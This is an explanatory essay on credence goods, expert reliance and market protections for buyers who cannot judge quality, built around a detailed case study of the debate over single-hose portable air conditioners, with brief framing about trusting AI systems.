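# Relying on experts when quality cannot be checked, and what this means for trusting AI systems

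## How buyers judge quality, and when they must depend on others

People rely on experts when they cannot judge for themselves the quality of what they buy or the truth of what they hear. A car owner pays for a repair without knowing whether the engine needed it. A patient takes a drug on a doctor's word, recovers, and cannot tell whether she would have recovered anyway. Economists study such cases as problems of information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about quality than the buyer. Philosophers study them as epistemic dependence, or holding a belief because an expert holds it, without having the expert's evidence or being able to assess it. Both literatures developed from the study of ordinary goods and human experts, but they now also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because people ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check.

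### Search, experience and credence goods

How much buyers must depend on others varies with when they can judge quality, if they ever can. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer discovers only in use. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, illustrated the distinction with the style of a dress and the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Their typical example was repair services.

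Economists use the term "credence goods" for two different situations, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Sometimes the buyer does not know what he needs, though he can see afterwards whether his problem is gone. A motorist can tell that his car runs again, but not whether a small adjustment would have worked as well as the new part. In other cases the buyer knows what he wants but cannot see whether he got it, as with organic food, electricity from low-emission plants, or tuna caught without harming dolphins. A shopper who eats the tuna can judge its taste, but not whether dolphins were harmed in catching it.

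A buyer of an experience good such as wine always values more quality, and at given prices he can say which quality he prefers. But a motorist who needs a repair gains nothing from work beyond what is sufficient, and he does not know how much is sufficient, so he lacks even a standard by which to complain.

Few purchases fall into only one category. Someone buying a new car can see the colour, count the seats, measure the boot and compare the price before signing. Within the first year, she will learn how much fuel it uses on her commute, how comfortable the seat is after four hours and how well the engine starts on a cold morning. Most owners never find out whether the body would hold in a collision at motorway speed, and those who do find out too late to choose a different car. Servicing has credence qualities too. If the owner has the timing belt replaced on the garage's advice and the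 engine keeps running, she cannot tell whether the work prevented a failure or the old belt would have lasted for years.

The boundaries also depend on the buyer. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case there might be no credence problem.

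Information asymmetry likewise comes in more than one form. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, contrast the problem George Akerlof analysed in 1970, hidden characteristics of the thing on sale, with Darby and Karni's, which concerns the ability to assess what the customer needs. An honest and complete description of a used car would cure Akerlof's asymmetry, but a similar description of a gearbox replacement would not help a motorist judge whether to have one. Either asymmetry can lead buyers to leave a market altogether.

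### From inspection to reliance

As work becomes more specialised and products more complex, more of a product's qualities become hard for buyers to judge, partly because each person knows a smaller share of what goes into it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes an extreme case from particle physics. The experiment took about 50 person-years of work on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, and 99 people signed the resulting article. Hardwig reports that many of them would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. A refrigerator is simpler, but its buyer knows much less about the chemistry of the refrigerant and the metallurgy of the compressor than those physicists knew about one another's work.

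The other reason is cost. A check is worth making only if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose that a washing machine costs 400 dollars, that one model in twenty is worthless, and that a laboratory test would reveal which. The test is worth at most 20 dollars to a single buyer, a twentieth of the machine's price. If the test costs 20,000 dollars, no sensible buyer will commission it alone, and she will buy without knowing whether the machine works. But two thousand buyers could cover the cost by paying 10 dollars each, and each would pay less than the test is worth to her.

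The history of consumer goods in the twentieth century follows this logic fairly closely. A grocer's customer could look at and smell food from an open barrel before paying, but not food in a sealed tin or printed packet. Buyers could still mostly judge packaged food, because they bought it often and ate it soon, so last week's tin was a fair guide to this week's. Household appliances were harder to judge. *A Theoretical Exploration of Consumer Engineering* (Godley and Heron, 2019) explains that buyers of durable goods seldom have a previous purchase to go by, and once they own the machine they have little reason to keep sampling alternatives. In 1952 the market researcher Alfred Politz concluded that "consumers do not know what they want and why they act." Godley and Heron's explanation is that finding out is too expensive for them. Business customers typically understand much better what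 they require of a new product, and they write specifications and invite tenders, which a household buying one refrigerator does not do.

Consumer-testing organisations spread the cost of testing products over many buyers. The engineer F. J. Schlink and the writer Stuart Chase founded Consumers' Research in the United States in 1929 to test products and sell the results to subscribers. The idea lasted, but few shoppers used it. A working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed the empirical studies and found that people normally visited only a few shops and rarely consulted unbiased third parties, except when buying the most expensive durables. One reason was that they could draw on past experience, which is sensible for tinned food but much less so for a machine bought every fifteen years.

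Buyers could not safely judge quality by price either. A report from NIST, the US standards agency, drew on three studies that compared prices with the ratings in two testing magazines, *Consumer Reports* and *Consumers' Research Magazine*. Price and quality had a significant positive relation in 27 per cent of the tests from 1960–67 and 31 per cent of those from 1970–77. The average rank correlation was 0.36 in the earlier period and 0.27 in the later one, where 1 means that the more expensive product is always better and 0 means that price and quality are unrelated. These figures take the testers' ratings as the measure of quality, and a buyer who cared about something the testers left out may have reasonably paid for it. Even so, they suggest that shoppers who relied on price instead of inspecting products would often have misjudged their quality.

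A published rating gives buyers information about quality that they could not otherwise get before paying. For example, a car buyer cannot see crash protection in a showroom, but she can look up the car's safety rating online. She still has not inspected the crash protection herself, so she is trusting the testing body instead of the manufacturer.

### When deferring is rational

Hardwig defends such trust against an old ideal of rationality that makes it look like a failing. He considers an expert, a layperson and a proposition, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that a stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. The expert has evidence for the proposition, meaning facts and arguments that count towards its truth. The layperson has none, but she may have good reasons to believe that the expert has carried out the inquiry needed to obtain it. Hardwig holds that these reasons are enough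 to make her belief in the proposition rational. He holds this even though she has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and perhaps never could be, cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. His own example is relativity, a theory he believes. After struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he doubts that any amount of effort would enable him to obtain the evidence for it.

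The argument rests mostly on what would follow from denying its conclusion. If only first-hand evidence could make a belief rational, a very large part of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. Hardwig finds this paradoxical. An opponent could accept it, but would then need a term other than "rational" to distinguish believing an oncologist from believing a horoscope.

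Hardwig also argues that it can be irrational to think for oneself, which Kant made a basic rule for avoiding error. A layperson who overrules an expert replaces a sustained inquiry with a casual one, and wherever sustained inquiry helps at all, the expert is less likely to be mistaken. A patient should therefore not diagnose herself, even after reading up a little. She may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge their merit, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

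Experts know better than a layperson only within their expertise. A mechanic who knows more about carburettors than the car's owner still has to ask the owner when the stalling began. When experts disagree and no one can rank them, Hardwig's layperson must suspend belief or choose on an admittedly nonrational basis, and if she cannot find out who the experts are, she cannot rationally defer to them. Dellsén adds, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, that thinking for oneself remains an appropriate ideal for those who serve as experts. That seems right, and Hardwig has a reason to agree, since he holds that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

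Hardwig's most criticized claim is that a layperson's good reasons to believe that an expert has evidence for a proposition are not themselves evidence for it. He argues that learning that the expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the proposition. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disagrees, arguing that a good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons is evidence for the layperson. He also thinks the claim conflicts with Hardwig's own picture of science, in which scientists take most of what they know from other scientists. Moretti spells out this conflict in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. Suppose a chemist tells a customer something she learned from a colleague. If testimony is never evidence, the chemist has no evidence for what she says, and the customer trusts her because he falsely believes that she does. Much ordinary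 trust in experts would then rest on the same mistake.

Moretti adds an argument from probability, in which anything that raises the probability of a claim counts as evidence for it. An expert's statement makes it more probable that the expert has strong evidence, and the existence of strong evidence makes the claim more probable. It does not always follow that the statement makes the claim more probable. A theorem due to Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche shows that it does follow if hearing the statement would not make the claim less probable to someone who already knows whether the expert has the evidence.

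Some invented figures show the effect. A motorist thinks the carburettor is 90 per cent likely to be at fault if her mechanic has found good evidence of it, and 20 per cent likely if he has not. Before he speaks, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he has found such evidence, so her confidence that the carburettor is at fault is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 34 per cent. After he blames the carburettor, she raises the chance that he has found evidence to 80 per cent. Her confidence that it is at fault rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 per cent, although she has not looked under the bonnet.

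Moretti concedes that Hardwig could reply that he means evidence for the community as a whole, which gains none when a statement is repeated. This would save Hardwig's claim by making it much less interesting, and Moretti thinks it would leave the conflict about science unchanged. Almassi's position seems stronger, and it is also more useful to a buyer, because evidence comes in degrees and she can ask how much evidence a particular expert's word provides. Either way, Hardwig is right that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. If the expert's inquiry was poor, the layperson's care in choosing whom to believe will not make up for it.

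### Sellers and critics

The worth of an expert's word depends a good deal on what the expert gains by giving it. Suppose the motorist's mechanic blames the carburettor in every stalling car he sees. His diagnosis then does not make it more likely that he has found evidence. That chance stays at 20 per cent, and her confidence should stay at 34 per cent.

Hardwig allows that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He notes that such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts. Colleagues can test a biased physicist's arguments, but a layperson has to accept or reject his conclusion based on how much they trust him.

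Sellers, who profit if the buyer says yes, are different from critics, meaning anyone else who judges quality for buyers, such as reviewers, testing bodies, certifiers or auditors. Nelson assumes that producers advertise in order to sell and have no direct interest in informing anyone, but he finds that buyers can still believe some of their claims. With search qualities, the customer will see the dress before paying, so the seller gains from exaggerating only up to the cost of her trip to the shop. With experience qualities, the seller needs her to come back. Nelson gives the example of the claim that Pepto-Bismol is a remedy for upset stomachs. It turns away customers with athlete's foot, and once people buy the product for their stomachs, the maker does best by producing something that works on stomachs. The claim that it is the most soothing remedy carries no information, because the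 maker of the least soothing one would have the same incentive to say so. These safeguards all depend on the customer eventually noticing that a claim was false, so they don't back a seller's claims about credence qualities, where she does not notice.

One remedy is to stop advisers from profiting on the sale of what they recommend. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of separating doctors from pharmacies. A doctor who does not sell the drug earns nothing extra by prescribing it. In Japan, where doctors often dispense what they prescribe, the economist Toshiaki Iizuka found that prescriptions responded to the markup on the drug even after he controlled for patients' health. Dulleck and colleagues cite this result as evidence that money affects expert advice. Separation makes the doctor a critic of the drug rather than its seller, but she still sells her own consultations.

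Critics have their own interests. A magazine needs readers and a certifier needs fees, and if the manufacturer pays those fees, the certifier's interests begin to resemble the seller's. Nelson holds that a buyer learns only one useful thing from a paid endorsement by an actor or announcer, which is that the brand advertises. A critic may also know less than the seller. A garage that has taken an engine apart knows more about it than an independent inspector who spends half an hour with the car, but an inspector on a fixed fee earns the same whatever he finds.

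## Working out whether the market still protects the buyer

A buyer who cannot judge quality and has no critic to ask may still end up with a decent product. Poor products may cost less, other customers may know what to look for, and the seller may fear for his reputation. These protections let most people buy a kettle without learning about kettles first. They weaken as defects become harder to notice, so a buyer deciding how far to trust a market has to work out how much protection is left.

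### Price

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof asked what happens when the owners of used cars know how good their cars are and buyers know only the average. In a rescaled version of his example, quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between. But buyers cannot tell one car from another, so all the cars must sell at the same price.

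With every car on the market, average quality is 50, and a buyer will pay up to 1.5 × 50, or 75. Owners whose cars are worth more than 75 to them then keep them. The remaining cars run from 0 to 75 and average 37.5, so buyers will now pay only about 56. Owners of cars worth more than that also leave, and the price drops to about 42. Each round cuts the price by another quarter, and it never settles above zero, because at any price p the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2 and are worth only 0.75p to a buyer. In the end nobody sells, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

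The collapse depends on the numbers. If buyers valued the cars at twice what their owners did, they would pay 100 for an average car and every owner would sell. A minimum standard also helps. Suppose the law keeps cars below 20 off the road. At a price of 60, the cars for sale would run from 20 to 60 and average 40. Buyers would value the average car at exactly 60, so cars up to that quality would still sell. A minimum of just over 33 would bring all the cars above it back onto the market.

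Akerlof's buyers miss out on sales that would have benefited them, but they never overpay on average, because they know the average quality of the cars on offer. Buyers without that knowledge are worse off. If they kept paying 75 after the best quarter of the cars had left the market, they would get cars worth 56 on average and lose about 19 on each. Used-car buyers would soon notice because cars break down, but buyers of a credence good might never find out, so their market could carry on at the high price for years. A busy market is therefore poor evidence that buyers are getting what they pay for.

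### Informed buyers

When a manufacturer sells the same kettle to everyone, customers who would notice a drop in quality can protect those who would not, because the manufacturer cannot lower the quality for only some of them. Suppose it earns 20 dollars on each kettle and could save another 5 by fitting a cheaper thermostat. If ten out of every hundred customers would recognise the cheaper part and buy elsewhere, the manufacturer would earn 2,000 dollars with the good thermostat and 2,250 with the cheap one (25 dollars from each of the remaining ninety), so it would fit the cheap one. If thirty would recognise it, the cheap thermostat would bring in only 1,750 dollars, so all hundred customers would get the good one.

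The manufacturer breaks even on cutting quality when twenty customers in a hundred can tell. In general, the informed share has to be at least s/(m + s) to remove the gain from cutting quality, where m is the margin on each sale and s is what the seller saves per sale by cutting it. If the margin on a kettle were 5 dollars instead of 20, half the customers would have to be informed, because losing a customer would cost the manufacturer less.

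The protection also fails if sellers can tell informed buyers from uninformed ones. A garage owner can often hear within a minute whether a customer knows anything about engines, and he can do honest work only for those who do. He has even more room to do this if he also decides what needs repairing.

Informed customers can also separate themselves from the rest. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2015) compared how people with different knowledge bought headache remedies. Pharmacists chose a national brand over the store brand 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. Store-brand aspirin has the same active ingredient and costs less, so the pharmacists' knowledge saved them money. But they saved it by buying a different product from the same shelf, and the national brands could still charge everyone else more. Their choices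 did not protect other shoppers, who would have to copy them to benefit.

Informed buyers protect other buyers only on the qualities they check. *Information gathering externalities in product markets* (Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat, 2007) gives the example of business schools. Students used to learn about a school by talking to its alumni. Published rankings then made it easy to compare average starting salaries, but gave little information about long-term careers. If more students then choose by starting salary, schools have reason to put their effort into raising it.

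Their model shows how this can harm buyers who make no mistakes. A monopolist's product has two attributes, A and B, each either good or bad. Attribute A is good half the time whatever the firm does, but the firm can invest to make B more likely to be good. Buyers differ in which attribute they care about more, and each can pay to check one of them before buying. The firm invests in B only to win the buyers who check it, and the chance that B is good equals twice the price times the share of buyers who check.

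Putting invented numbers into their equations illustrates the effect. Suppose a product that is good in both respects is worth 1 to a buyer, the price is 0.4, and checking costs 0.02 for B and 0.10 for A. Two thirds of buyers then check B, and it is good 53 per cent of the time. If the cost of checking A also falls to 0.02, only 48 per cent of buyers check B, and it is good only 38 per cent of the time. Buyers as a group end up about 6 per cent worse off, even though information has become cheaper. Each buyer who switched to checking A had good reasons to do so, but she didn't consider how her checking of B had benefited other buyers.

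With other numbers, buyers benefit when information is easier to get. But whether better-informed customers protect other shoppers depends on what they look at. When buying cars, they are more likely to look at comfort than crash protection.

### Reputation

A seller may also keep quality up because he expects to lose customers if they catch him cutting it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, pointed out that this works only if he earns enough from honest sales to have something to lose. A short formula, simpler than their model, shows why.

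Suppose that the seller earns a margin m in each period and could save s per period by cutting quality. The detection probability d is the chance that customers notice the cut and trace it to him, in which case they never come back. The discount factor δ is what a dollar due next period is worth to him now. If he cuts quality once, he gains s. With probability d he also loses every later margin, and that stream is worth δm + δ²m + δ³m and so on, which adds up to δm/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay as long as

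s ≤ d × δm/(1 − δ), which is the same as m ≥ s(1 − δ)/(δd).

When s = 10 and δ = 0.9, a margin of 1.1 is enough to keep the seller honest if customers always notice cheating. He needs 11 if they notice one time in ten, and 111 if they notice one time in a hundred. That last margin is eleven times what he would save by cheating, and few competitive markets allow one that large.

Customers detect a problem only if they notice that something is wrong and then blame the right cause. If half of them notice that a room stays warm, but only one in ten of those suspects the air conditioner, the chance of detection, d, is 0.05 and the seller needs a margin of 22.

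Rare purchases weaken reputation further. Suppose that customers replace a machine every ten years and that a seller who cheats them loses all their later orders, but nobody else's. A dollar ten years away is worth 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 cents. With 0.35 in place of 0.9 in the formula, he needs a margin of almost 19 on each machine, even if every customer notices. Reviews and gossip help because they let new customers punish him sooner, but they include only what earlier customers noticed.

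Competition is a problem for this account, because rivals who undercut one another also shrink the margin that keeps them honest. Klein and Leffler's answer was that sellers compete for the premium by spending it on things that lose their value if the brand fails, such as advertising and branded shop fittings. A buyer can see this spending but usually cannot see s or d, so a high price is weak evidence of honesty. When customers almost never notice a defect, a seller can charge the premium and still cut quality.

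Competition may also help, as long as buyers see something of quality before they choose. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) studies markets in which the price is fixed and each buyer gets an unreliable impression of each seller's quality. An insured driver choosing a repair shop is in roughly this position if she pays the same excess wherever she goes. If there is only one shop in town, customers have to turn it down when their impression is poor enough, even though some of the work they refuse would have been fine. If they always accepted, the owner would have no reason to do good work.

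Buyers have less need to walk away when there are more sellers. A seller who cuts quality becomes less likely to make the best impression, and this hurts him more when he has more rivals. Buyers can then accept weaker impressions without tempting him to cheat, so more sales go through at the same quality. With enough competition, quality rises too. All the sellers who stay in business offer the same quality, so whoever makes the best impression is just lucky. Buyers should still choose him, because choosing the best impression gives every seller a reason to keep quality up.

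In Wolitzky's model, however, nobody buys if impressions are too unreliable, no matter how many sellers there are. His buyers know what quality to expect and don't buy when it would be too low. Buyers who expected too much would keep buying, so in practice a market with the same failure could have dozens of brands and appear to be thriving.

### Complexity as a seller's choice

Sellers have some control over how hard their products are to judge. A bank can add contingencies to a savings product, or tie its payments to an index that few customers have heard of. People usually suspect that banks do this to hide something, and in many economic models they do, at least when some customers are unsophisticated. *The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco) shows that sellers may also add complexity when their customers are fully rational, and that complex products are not always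 bad.

In their model, a seller decides whether to make a good or bad product, and whether to make it easier or harder to understand. The buyer wants only a good product, but the seller earns more if the buyer accepts a bad one. The buyer studies the product before deciding, but may misread even a simple one.

Because buyers can misunderstand even clear terms, a bank may obscure the terms of a good product or make those of a bad one clear. Suppose that anyone who reads clear terms has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding them. If buyers trust banks enough to accept products without reading the terms, a bank with a good product would lose one sale in ten by making its terms clear, so it prefers them obscure. If buyers distrust banks and refuse anything they have not studied, a bank with a bad product sells nothing with obscure terms, but clear terms let it sell to the one reader in ten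 who misunderstands them. If clear terms ruled out all error, only good products would survive, and sellers would make them simple.

So a buyer can learn little about quality from complexity alone, and she has to ask why the seller is able to sell a complex product. Asriyan and colleagues find that when buyers want a product more, it becomes more complex and worse, because eager buyers give less weight to what they learn about it. When sellers' interests move closer to buyers', products become more complex and better, because buyers have good reason to trust the sellers. More competition makes products simpler and better in their model. Much of the earlier work predicts the opposite, that competing sellers make products harder to compare so that customers stop shopping around. The predictions differ because complexity in the earlier models makes it harder to search among rivals, whereas in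 this one it only affects how well the buyer understands the product in front of her.

### The single-hose air conditioner

An argument about air conditioners in April 2022 tested several of these protections. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating. Apart from evaporative coolers and one used unit, the top result was a portable air conditioner with 4.7 stars out of 5. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth (2022) argued that it had a serious design fault that its buyers had not noticed, and he used it to question whether people would find and fix the faults of AI systems by trial and error.

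The fault lies in how the machine gets rid of heat. An ideal air conditioner works like a refrigerator, moving heat from indoor air to outdoor air without mixing the two. A portable unit stands inside the room, so to do this it needs one hose to bring outdoor air in and another to blow it back out. A single-hose unit has only the exhaust hose. The US Department of Energy (2016) defines it as taking all the air for its hot side from the room it is cooling and blowing that air out of the window. This slightly lowers the pressure in the room, so warm outside air seeps in through gaps around the house, a process engineers call infiltration.

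The machine still cools the room, because the air it blows out is hotter than the air that replaces it. Wentworth clarified this after several readers took him to mean that it did not work at all. He was complaining that it wasted much of its cooling, and that buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood why. Of 104 reviews, only four gave it one star, and none mentioned that it pulled hot air into the house. Customers could feel cold air coming out of the front, and if the other rooms stayed warm, they could attribute that to the weather.

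In the reputation formula, the detection probability was close to zero. One owner of a single-hose unit wrote in the comments that he had been disappointed with his machine and had tried to spread the cool air around the house with fans. He had read several reviews before buying, and none mentioned the problem. He worked out the cause only later, when he happened to think about where the machine got its air.

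Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth had exaggerated. His estimate of the loss came from comparing two flows of heat. Each unit of air that leaves through the hose carries out heat in proportion to the difference between exhaust and indoor temperature. Each unit that seeps in brings back heat in proportion to the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature. The share of cooling lost is therefore

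(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor).

If the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 20 per cent when the room is at 80°F and the outside air is at 90°F, and 50 per cent when the room is at 70°F and the outside air is at 100°F. Christiano thought 25–30 per cent was typical.

He argued that many customers could reasonably accept such a loss for a machine that was easier to set up. People also care most about the room they are sitting in and judge an air conditioner by how cool that room feels. He guessed that buyers overrated single-hose units by only about 10 per cent on average.

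### What the official rating and the reviewers measured

Christiano also pointed out that the official ratings already counted infiltration, so a shopper who compared them would see the loss without having to understand it. The Department of Energy's 2016 procedure does adjust a machine's cooling capacity for the warm air it draws in. It also requires manufacturers to test units that can run with either one hose or two in both configurations.

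The problem was the weather the test assumed. The rating is a weighted average of a machine's performance at two outdoor temperatures, 95°F and 83°F, with the room at 80°F in both cases. Wentworth looked up the weights and found that the milder condition counted for 80 per cent. Most of the score therefore came from a test in which it was only 3°F warmer outside than inside. Infiltration does little harm in those conditions, but few people would use the machine on such a day.

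The average loss under Christiano's own formula depends heavily on how the test conditions are weighted. With the exhaust at 130°F, the loss is 30 per cent at the hotter condition and 6 per cent at the milder one, which gives a weighted average of about 11 per cent. Among products on sale, he found that single-hose models did score roughly 10 to 15 per cent below similar two-hose ones. He agreed that the test was too generous to single-hose models, but thought it was reasonable to within a few degrees because 95°F days are rare in most of the United States. When he assumed a more realistic gap of 10°F between indoors and outdoors, his estimate of the loss returned to 25–30 per cent.

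Shoppers also have to see a rating for it to help them. The Amazon listing for the unit with 4.7 stars left out its adjusted capacity. The listing included an official efficiency score, which Christiano considered mediocre, but the seller described the machine as super efficient.

Regulators were slow to act on what they knew. The Department of Energy wrote the first national efficiency standards for portable air conditioners in 2016. According to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for such rules, the department delayed publishing them until the courts forced it to, and they took effect only in January 2025. The department also adopted a new test procedure meant to better reflect real use (Department of Energy, 2023), but manufacturers do not have to use it until the department sets new standards based on it. The Northwest Energy Efficiency Alliance and another regional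 body had warned that the existing tests could make portable units look more efficient than window units, when the opposite is generally true.

A shopper might also turn to product reviewers. Wirecutter, the *New York Times*'s review site, had tested one convertible machine with one hose and with two, and found little difference. Wentworth first guessed that the testers had worked in cool weather, but Christiano showed him that this was probably wrong. Wentworth then attributed the result to where they had measured the temperature, three and six feet from the machine, because infiltration would show up mainly in the far corners and in other rooms. Christiano thought the measurements would still pick up warm air entering the room and would miss only the effect on the rest of the building.

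By then Wirecutter's top recommendation was a two-hose model, but it cost about three times as much as the one Wentworth had found, and the site's budget choice had a single hose. A shopper who followed the reviewers might have bought the better design even though no one had measured its main advantage.

### Testing the second hose

Wentworth planned to add a second hose, made of cardboard, to his single-hose air conditioner. He published the plan and his prediction in *Preregistration* (Wentworth, 2022) before running the test, so that he could not choose a convenient measure afterwards. He would run the machine in a closed bedroom with one hose and then with two, wait for the temperature to settle, and compare how far the room stayed below the outdoor temperature. He was about 90 per cent confident that this difference would be at least 50 per cent greater with two hoses, and his middle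 estimate was that it would double. Christiano's estimate of a 25–30 per cent loss from using one hose implied a gain of 33–43 per cent from adding the second.

Both estimates were too high. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth (2022) reported that with the fan on low, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a gain of 10 per cent. With the fan on high, the differences were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a gain of 19 per cent.

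A control run with the machine off suggested why. The room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, because of the building and the cooler rooms around it, so the machine hadn't caused most of the difference Wentworth had planned to measure. He reanalysed the data by comparing each room temperature with the 68.9°F from the control run. On the high fan setting, the machine had cooled the room to 2.6°F below that with one hose and 5.1°F below it with two, so the second hose had roughly doubled the cooling.

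This reanalysis is reasonable but much weaker evidence than the planned test would have been, as Wentworth warned. He chose the new measure after seeing that the old one contradicted him, and the new one agreed with his original guess. He also did the control run in the evening, when it was 82°F outside instead of 85–88°F, which made the machine's effect look smaller in both versions and so exaggerated the ratio between them. One commenter allowed for the cooler evening and got a gain of about 60 per cent on high and 30 per cent on low. The runs were also short, lasting about an hour at most. Another commenter, who had worked on energy efficiency, noted that each should have lasted more than a day because a building takes about a day to respond to a change in heat.

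The two men later came closer to agreement through calculation than through experiment. The exhaust turned out to be much cooler than the 130°F Christiano had assumed, which doubled his estimate of the loss. Probably only about half of the air the machine blew out led to extra air seeping in, which halved the estimate. Removing moisture from the humid incoming air also takes energy, which raised the estimate by about half. They settled on a loss of 40 per cent, so a machine with two hoses would provide about two thirds more cooling than one with a single hose.

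| Source of the estimate | Extra cooling from a second hose |
|---|---|
| Wentworth's forecast | At least 50%, middle estimate 100% |
| Christiano's forecast | 33–43% |
| Test as planned | 10% on low fan, 19% on high |
| Wentworth's reanalysis | About 100% on high fan |
| Reanalysis allowing for the cooler evening | About 30% on low fan, 60% on high |
| Later calculation, accepted by both | About 67% |

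### Whether the buyers were making a mistake

Even a gain of two thirds would not necessarily mean that buyers were wrong to choose a single hose. One commenter, who had developed consumer products, argued that the machine had done its job. It was above 85°F outside, and one hose had cooled the bedroom to about 66°F, cooler than many people would want. Cooling it to 64°F with a second hose would be of little use to someone already comfortable. The extra cooling would matter more on a hotter day, or in a room without cool rooms next to it.

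The two sides also disagreed about the cost. Wentworth found replacement hoses for about 20 dollars, which is little compared with the 300 to 500 dollars the machine costs. The product developer answered that a proper two-hose machine needs more than an extra hose, and that an existing model with a hose added would compare badly with machines designed for two. Others mentioned extra ducting, a second fan, more noise and a wider window fitting. Another commenter, who had worked on federal efficiency rules, still thought the second hose worthwhile. He supposed that it added 30 dollars to the price of a 200-dollar machine and 25 per cent to its cooling. Cooling would then rise by a larger percentage than the price, so a customer could buy a smaller two-hose machine and spend less for the same cooling, even if she used it for only a week a year.

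Some buyers had made an informed choice. One commenter knew about two-hose machines but bought a single-hose one because it was cheaper and he expected to move it every day. Another found that a large Dutch online shop labelled 694 models by number of hoses, and only 3 had two. He took this as strong evidence that the market was giving people what they needed, since Dutch summers are seldom hot enough to justify a better machine. But a shop would stock the same range if its customers had never heard of infiltration, so the count does not show whether most buyers knew what they were choosing.

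The reviews are not conclusive either. None mentioned infiltration, which suggests most of the reviewers had not thought of it. But one commenter who preferred two-hose machines said he would not have bothered to mention it in a review, because he assumed everybody knew. A customer's silence may therefore mean she has not noticed a defect, or that she knows about it and does not mind.

The case does show that a product can have both a sizeable defect and a nearly perfect rating, and that the defect can persist long after experts have understood it. The Department of Energy and the companies selling two-hose machines knew about infiltration. But as Wentworth noted, selling a single-hose machine remains profitable as long as the typical customer doesn't know about it. So a shopper should give little weight to thousands of happy customers when she cares about a quality they could not have observed.

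The case does not show how common such defects are. Wentworth acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the example, so being right about it would add little support to his general view, while being wrong would count against it. The case also does not show that the market had failed these particular buyers. His central claim was that they would have chosen differently if they had understood the problem, but he tested this only indirectly, by measuring the temperature of a bedroom. A more direct test would have been to explain infiltration to half of a group of shoppers, offer all of them both kinds of machine at realistic prices, and compare what the two halves chose.

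## Buying from an expert who both diagnoses and sells

The person who repairs a washing machine usually diagnoses the fault too. Doctors, dentists, mechanics and computer repairers mostly work the same way. This saves the client a second visit, but the person who decides how much work she needs also profits from doing it. Like a kettle manufacturer, a repairer can sell something that is worse than it seems, but he can also sell a client a good part she doesn't need.

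### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Suppose a car is leaking coolant because of either a worn gasket or a cracked radiator. A dishonest mechanic can exploit the owner in three ways. He can undertreat her by providing less than she needs, such as replacing the gasket when the radiator is cracked, so that the leak returns a few days later. He can overtreat her by providing more than she needs, such as replacing the radiator when a new gasket would have stopped the leak. Or he can overcharge her by replacing the gasket but billing her for a radiator.

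The car owner will notice only undertreatment, because after overtreatment or overcharging her car runs just as well as it would after an honest repair. Undertreatment wastes everything she spent on the repair, and overtreatment wastes the extra cost of a radiator when a new gasket would have been enough. Overcharging wastes nothing at first because it only moves money from the owner to the mechanic, but drivers who expect it may put off repairs their cars need.

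A mechanic who can get away with billing for a radiator without fitting it (overcharging) has no reason to fit an unnecessary one (overtreatment), because billing falsely costs the mechanic less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that overtreatment becomes a problem only when clients can check what the seller did. If an owner starts asking for proof that the work was done, the mechanic may therefore switch from false bills to unnecessary repairs.

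### When prices keep the seller honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a model to work out when the market would keep such a seller honest. Each client has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment solves, or a major one, which only an expensive treatment solves. She knows how likely each is, but not which she has. Sellers post a price for each treatment. The client picks a seller, who diagnoses her problem without error, treats her and sends the bill.

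In this model, sellers treat everyone correctly if three conditions hold. The first, homogeneity, is that all clients are equally likely to have a major problem and value a solution equally. The second, commitment, is that once the seller has diagnosed the client's problem, she goes through with the treatment and he provides it at the price he posted. The third is that the client has at least one of two safeguards, liability or verifiability. Liability means the seller must solve her problem, so he cannot undertreat her. Verifiability means she can confirm which treatment she got, though not whether she needed it, so he cannot overcharge her.

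An example with the numbers Dulleck and colleagues used to test the model in the laboratory shows how the safeguards work. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the client. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one 6, and half of all clients need the expensive one. Prices are whole numbers, and anyone who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Several sellers compete, and each can serve more than one client.

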